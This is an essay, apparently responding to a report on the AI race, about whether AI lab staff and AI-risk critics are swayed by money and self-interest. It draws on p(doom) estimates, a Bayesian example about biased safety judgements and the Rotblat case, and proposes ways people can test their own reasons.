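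People in AI casually compare their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction, and double-digit answers are normal. The former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence put his between 10 and 90 percent. In 2023, Amodei estimated 10 to 25 percent, then added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". The Institute sees this as the kind of reassurance people give when they have stopped noticing how bad a number is.

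The comparison with anesthesia is a good one because it doesn't assume anyone is greedy or stupid. But anesthetists were trying to lower a death rate and could see when it fell, whereas AI researchers can only guess when AGI will arrive. Sharing that guess can also be a sign of honesty, and the field wouldn't be safer if nobody gave an estimate.

The Institute also points to the ordinary optimism of people who start big projects, and suspects that some lab leaders have never really *felt* what they say they believe. Its main example is Altman's remark, made before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably destroy the world but that "there will be great companies" before it does. The Institute argues that someone who pictured their friends and their friends' children dead would show some grief or a desperate wish to prevent it. It guesses that people who talk as Altman did want to sound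 visionary and unworried.

A few people avoid the problem by denying that human extinction would be so bad. Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI that learns by trial and error, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Someone might hold these views for good reasons, but they are also very convenient for anyone building our successors.

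People's tone is weak evidence of what they believe. Surgeons joke during operations, and people who know they will die still plan holidays. The Institute's account also fits the founders of 2015 better than the employees of 2026. Marks wrote that many of his colleagues "desperately want to slow down", which is the feeling the Institute finds missing. The Institute admits that much of its account is guesswork and that some of its explanations may be unnecessary, since people often do harmful things that bring them money and status now and cause trouble later.

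### What people at the labs say about it

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that very rapid progress leading to transformative AI was more likely than not, but added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It also noted that almost everyone who had ever said they were working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so".

Anthropic admitted that it might be biased about how fast AI would advance, not about whether the company should exist or was safer than its rivals. It argued that even if it was biased, the prediction was too plausible to dismiss, so companies, governments and others should put serious effort into preparing. That is a good argument for preparing but a much weaker one for building frontier models, because a company that builds them needs to be right about both the speed of progress and its own effect on the race.

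Sun interviewed researchers at the frontier labs for about an hour each, off the record. One of her questions was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Nearly all said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Their reasons for building AI anyway included optimism about what it could do for humanity, a belief that it was coming regardless, and a wish to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed.

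The last of these reasons is the most revealing, because it gets stronger as AGI gets nearer. Someone who thinks ordinary workers will soon have no way to earn a living has a selfish reason to join a lab quickly, and the same belief makes the job look historically important. The researchers probably spoke more freely off the record than they would have in public. But Sun doesn't say how many of them gave each reason, and some were her friends. Even frank people also can't tell a journalist about self-deception they haven't noticed.

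### The same charge against the critics

Defenders of faster AI development make the same accusation against people who warn about AI's dangers. By their figures, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. Its donors give because they think AI may soon kill everyone, so the donations might stop if Yudkowsky and Soares announced that the risk was low. Safety evaluators, grantmakers and campaigners also depend on there being a danger to work on.

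Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters reply that both could earn as much elsewhere, and that the founder of a successful AI company could become a billionaire. Yudkowsky has also changed the Institute's purpose twice. In 2001, when it was still trying to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, he told its main funder that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical work on alignment wouldn't be finished in time, and the Institute turned mostly to warning the public. He has said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind again.

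This record is evidence that he can change his mind even when he loses something by it. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show what would happen if he became convinced the danger was small. He would lose more than a salary, since he has warned about AI for most of his adult life and many people admire him for it.

The financial incentives at the labs are much bigger, but money may not be the strongest influence on either side. People also want their friends' respect and want to feel that their life's work was worthwhile. A cofounder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, answered a similar accusation by noting that he had publicly doubted the case for an AI pause long before he started the company. That is a fair defense against the claim that the company changed his mind, and Yudkowsky can use the same defense against the claim that his salary changed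 his.

### A suspect belief can still be true

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer didn't prove that smoking caused it. He suggested that some gene might make people both enjoy tobacco and get cancer. Fisher was a smoker, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* uses him as an example of self-delusion. But he was right that a correlation alone doesn't prove a cause. Other evidence about smoking showed that his conclusion was wrong, and his critics needed that evidence because the fact that he smoked didn't refute his argument.

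Anthropic, by contrast, had a motive to expect rapid AI progress, which may have biased its staff. But whatever led them to expect it, they were right, because progress since 2023 has been rapid.

A person's motives matter more when we have to rely on their word. Suppose a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a neutral inspector would call 90 percent of safe models safe, but also 20 percent of unsafe ones. If she calls this model safe, the chance that it is rises to 82 percent. Now suppose an employee who badly wants to release it would call 98 percent of safe models safe, but also 70 percent of unsafe ones. If he calls it safe, the chance rises only to 58 percent. If he calls it *unsafe*, though, the chance that he is right is 94 percent, compared with 89 percent for the inspector.

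So we should discount a lab's reassurances and take its employees' warnings seriously. By the same reasoning, if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that a superintelligence was safe to build, that would be strong evidence. When people on either side publish an argument that others can check, we have much less need to ask who is paying them.

### Telling a reason from a rationalization

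The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't, and he left. He was leaving his most important colleagues, and security officials falsely accused him of meeting Soviet agents. He didn't expect his departure to affect the bomb's development. But he later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to work on nuclear arms control, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

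Other physicists had also feared a Nazi bomb. Robert Wilson half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but he stayed until the bombing of Japan and later regretted staying. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, later explained the work partly by the appeal of the technical problem.

Rotblat stopped working on the bomb when his fear of Germany no longer applied, which shows that the fear was his real reason. Wilson's decision to stay doesn't prove that his fear had been an excuse. The war with Japan wasn't over, and people can honestly find a new reason to continue what they started. But someone in that position should ask whether the new reason would have persuaded them to join in the first place. Lab employees who joined when they were worried about Google, and now cite China, can ask themselves the same question.

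Rotblat's case was unusually easy because his reason depended on a single enemy and a fact the Allies could find out. The reason "someone else would build it anyway" may never stop applying as clearly, so it helps to name stopping conditions in advance, before a new reason can replace the old one.

The lawsuit experiments suggest another test, in which people judge the evidence before they know whose side it helps. A lab could collect descriptions of safety incidents from several companies, remove the names and ask its staff to grade each company's response. If they rated their own company no higher than its rivals when they couldn't recognize it, they would have less reason to be sure that theirs was the careful one. New employees could do this before their first day, when they have had less time to start taking the company's side.

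Listing the weaknesses in one's own case is even easier. In the experiments, knowing about the bias changed nothing, but writing down specific problems with their own case helped people correct for it. Anthropic's statement that it might be biased is close to the approach that failed. Joe Carlsmith listed specific problems at length when he joined Anthropic. Doing so is no guarantee, since a clever person can list ten objections and find a reply to each. The students in the experiments were also guessing a judge's award, not deciding how to spend their lives. A harder version would be to let an opponent choose the objections, which the Institute could try too.

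A researcher can also test their reason for building AGI by imagining that every lab in the world agreed to stop and inspectors could prove that they had. Someone who builds AGI only because others would build it less safely should feel relieved. If their first reaction is disappointment, they probably had another reason.
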